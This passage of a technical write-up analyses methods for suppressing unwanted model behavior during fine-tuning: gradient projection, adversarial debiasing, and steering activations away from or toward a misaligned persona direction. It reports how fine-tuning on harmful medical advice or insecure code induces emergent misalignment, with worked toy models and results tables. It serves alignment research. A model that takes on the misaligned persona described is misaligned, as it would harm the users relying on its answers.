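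| two-sided projection | (0, 4) | 0 | (0, 4) | 0 |
| add a | (4, 4) | −4η | (−2, 4) | +2η |
| one-sided projection, then add a | (4, 4) | −4η | (1, 4) | −η |
| two-sided projection, then add a | (1, 4) | −η | (1, 4) | −η |

Neither reason for the two terms requires a two-sided projection. On the agreeing gradient, the one-sided version, which SafeGrad uses, lowers P four times as much and makes more progress on the task. The two-sided version has one advantage in that α and a alone determine how fast P falls, so noise in the task gradient does not add to the push.

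The push also removes the guarantee that the task loss won't rise. On the conflicting gradient, it reduces the first-order decrease in task loss from 16η to 13η, and with α above 16/3 the task loss would rise.

A small synthetic test shows why blocking may not be enough. The model's inputs were the protected attribute r, which was 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement that was on average 1 higher when r was 1. Ordinary training gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. Holding the weight of r at zero would still have left the predictions dependent on r, because the measurement carries information about r. Adversarial training cancelled this dependence by pushing the weight of r below zero, to −0.6, and giving the measurement a weight of 0.6.

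The main experiment predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for women and men became almost equal:

| Error rate (%) | Women, ordinary | Women, debiased | Men, ordinary | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false positives | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| false negatives | 44.9 | 44.6 | 36.7 | 43.5 |

Part of this equality came from making more errors. False positives more than doubled for women, and false negatives rose by about 7 points for men.

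These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the income model was a simple logistic regression. Training was also unstable, so Zhang and colleagues had to increase α over time while reducing the learning rate, and they warn that poor settings quickly make training diverge. They did not test the projection and the push separately.

Later work gives some theoretical support for pushing against the unwanted behavior. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) proves that raising the loss of a linear adversary reduces bias if the main model's accuracy stays the same.

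### Steering away from a persona can strengthen it

Another way to push against an unwanted behavior is to change the model's activations during training. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the parameters of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while subtracting a misaligned persona direction from the activations at three layers. They stopped subtracting it before testing the models on general questions. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers over three training runs.

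| Change to activations during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.2 | 19.2 |
| persona direction subtracted | 49.7 | 28.4 |
| random direction of the same size | 15.5 to 19.4 | 12.0 |

Subtracting the persona direction increased misalignment in every run on both models, but stronger steering did not always increase it more. In one run with the 7B model, misalignment rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at half strength and 51.2% at full strength. In the only 32B run that included both strengths, it rose from 22.1% to 33.5% at half strength and 31.3% at full strength.

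Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the subtraction by moving the model further toward the persona. To see how this could happen, suppose the persona's activation is p = w + s, where the weights produce w and steering adds s. The training loss is ½(p − 2)², so the model fits the data best when p = 2. Training starts at w = 0, and the developer removes s after training.

| Intervention during training | s | w after training | p in use |
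|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| steer away from the persona | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| steer toward the persona | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| set p to zero by projection | – | 0 | 0 |

Steering away from the persona makes the weights produce more of it, and the extra amount remains when steering stops. Projection avoids this because it stops the training signal from reaching w.

Drake and Eberstadt think the type of training data also matters. In their insecure-code experiment, projecting out the persona direction reduced misalignment, and two more runs gave the same result. They suggest that with insecure code the persona is only a shortcut to a lower training loss, while with openly harmful medical advice it is part of a broader solution, so pushing against it causes the model to compensate.

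But the two experiments also differed in the intervention and training method. The insecure-code experiment used projection and LoRA, while the medical experiment used subtraction and updated all parameters. The small example predicts opposite results for projection and subtraction even on the same data. Nadaf also prevented misalignment caused by openly harmful financial advice by projecting a persona out of the activations, which suggests that the intervention matters at least as much as the type of data.

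### Why adding the unwanted direction can help

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead adds the persona direction during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to shift along that direction to fit the data. In the small example, the added 2 already fits the data, so w stays at zero and the persona is absent once steering stops.

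The strength has to suit the data. With s = 1, the weights would still learn half of the persona. With s = 3, they would learn to produce −1, which might remove something useful.

Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering with persona vectors, which nearly eliminated general misalignment but also weakened the narrow behavior. Tests of this method should include a random direction as a control, because even random steering lowered misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's medical experiment.

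Drake and Eberstadt also added their persona direction while fine-tuning all parameters of the 32B model on insecure code. On average, 0.50% of answers were misaligned both with and without steering. Since there was almost no misalignment to prevent, this doesn't test whether the method helps, but it suggests that adding a harmful direction during training doesn't necessarily make the finished model harmful.

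### How far should a one-sided rule let a behavior fall?

The failure of steering away is not direct evidence against one-sided gradient projection. Steering shifts the activations only during training, and the weights learn to compensate for a shift that is later removed. A one-sided projection edits only the weight updates, so the finished model keeps any drop in the behavior score.

BLOCK-EM also allows harmful features to decrease, and it still suppressed misalignment well. However, the autoencoder's activations are never negative, so these features can only fall to zero, whereas a score based on a linear direction in the weights has no lower limit.

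Letting a score fall could still strengthen the behavior on some questions if training can reach the behavior by another route. Suppose two routes contribute w and v, and the training data fit best when w + v = 2. Then v has to grow to 2 if a two-sided rule holds w at 0, but to 3 if a one-sided rule has let w fall to −1. The total is the same on the training data, but the behavior is stronger under the one-sided rule on a question that activates only the second route. This example combines the compensation seen with steering and the rerouting seen with BLOCK-EM, but neither study measured whether it happens under gradient projection.

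A strong push from the data makes this less likely, because the one-sided drift described earlier then almost stops. If the overlaps average −2σ, where σ is their standard deviation, the score falls by less than 0.01ησ per step, compared with 0.4ησ when they average zero.

Even harmless data may push a model toward a persona. Before fine-tuning the 32B model, Drake and Eberstadt moved its activations toward the persona and measured how the training loss changed. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code, compared with about zero for a random direction. Since moving toward the persona lowered the loss on both datasets, a one-sided rule on these activations would act on both, and the sign of the overlap alone would not show which dataset was harmful.

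A simple way to limit the drift is to compare the score with its starting value, as BLOCK-EM does. In the constraint of Entesari and Fazlyab, a·u ≥ κP, let P be the current score minus the starting score, and set κ to 1/η. The score can then fall and rise again, but to first order it cannot rise above its starting value. With a constant direction of length 1 and normally distributed overlaps that average zero, the mean fall after n steps is

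0.4ησ (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n) ≈ 0.8ησ√n

This grows much more slowly than the fall under the ordinary one-sided rule. The table gives the mean change in the score, in units of ησ.

| Rule | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| no rise at any step | −40 | −3,990 |
| no rise above the starting value | −7 | −79 |
| no movement either way | 0 | 0 |

The starting value is a sensible limit when fine-tuning introduces the behavior, as in emergent misalignment. If the original model already shows it, as with a political slant or a habit of agreeing with users, the developer may want to lower the score. With a lower limit, the constraint would push the score down only until it reached that limit.
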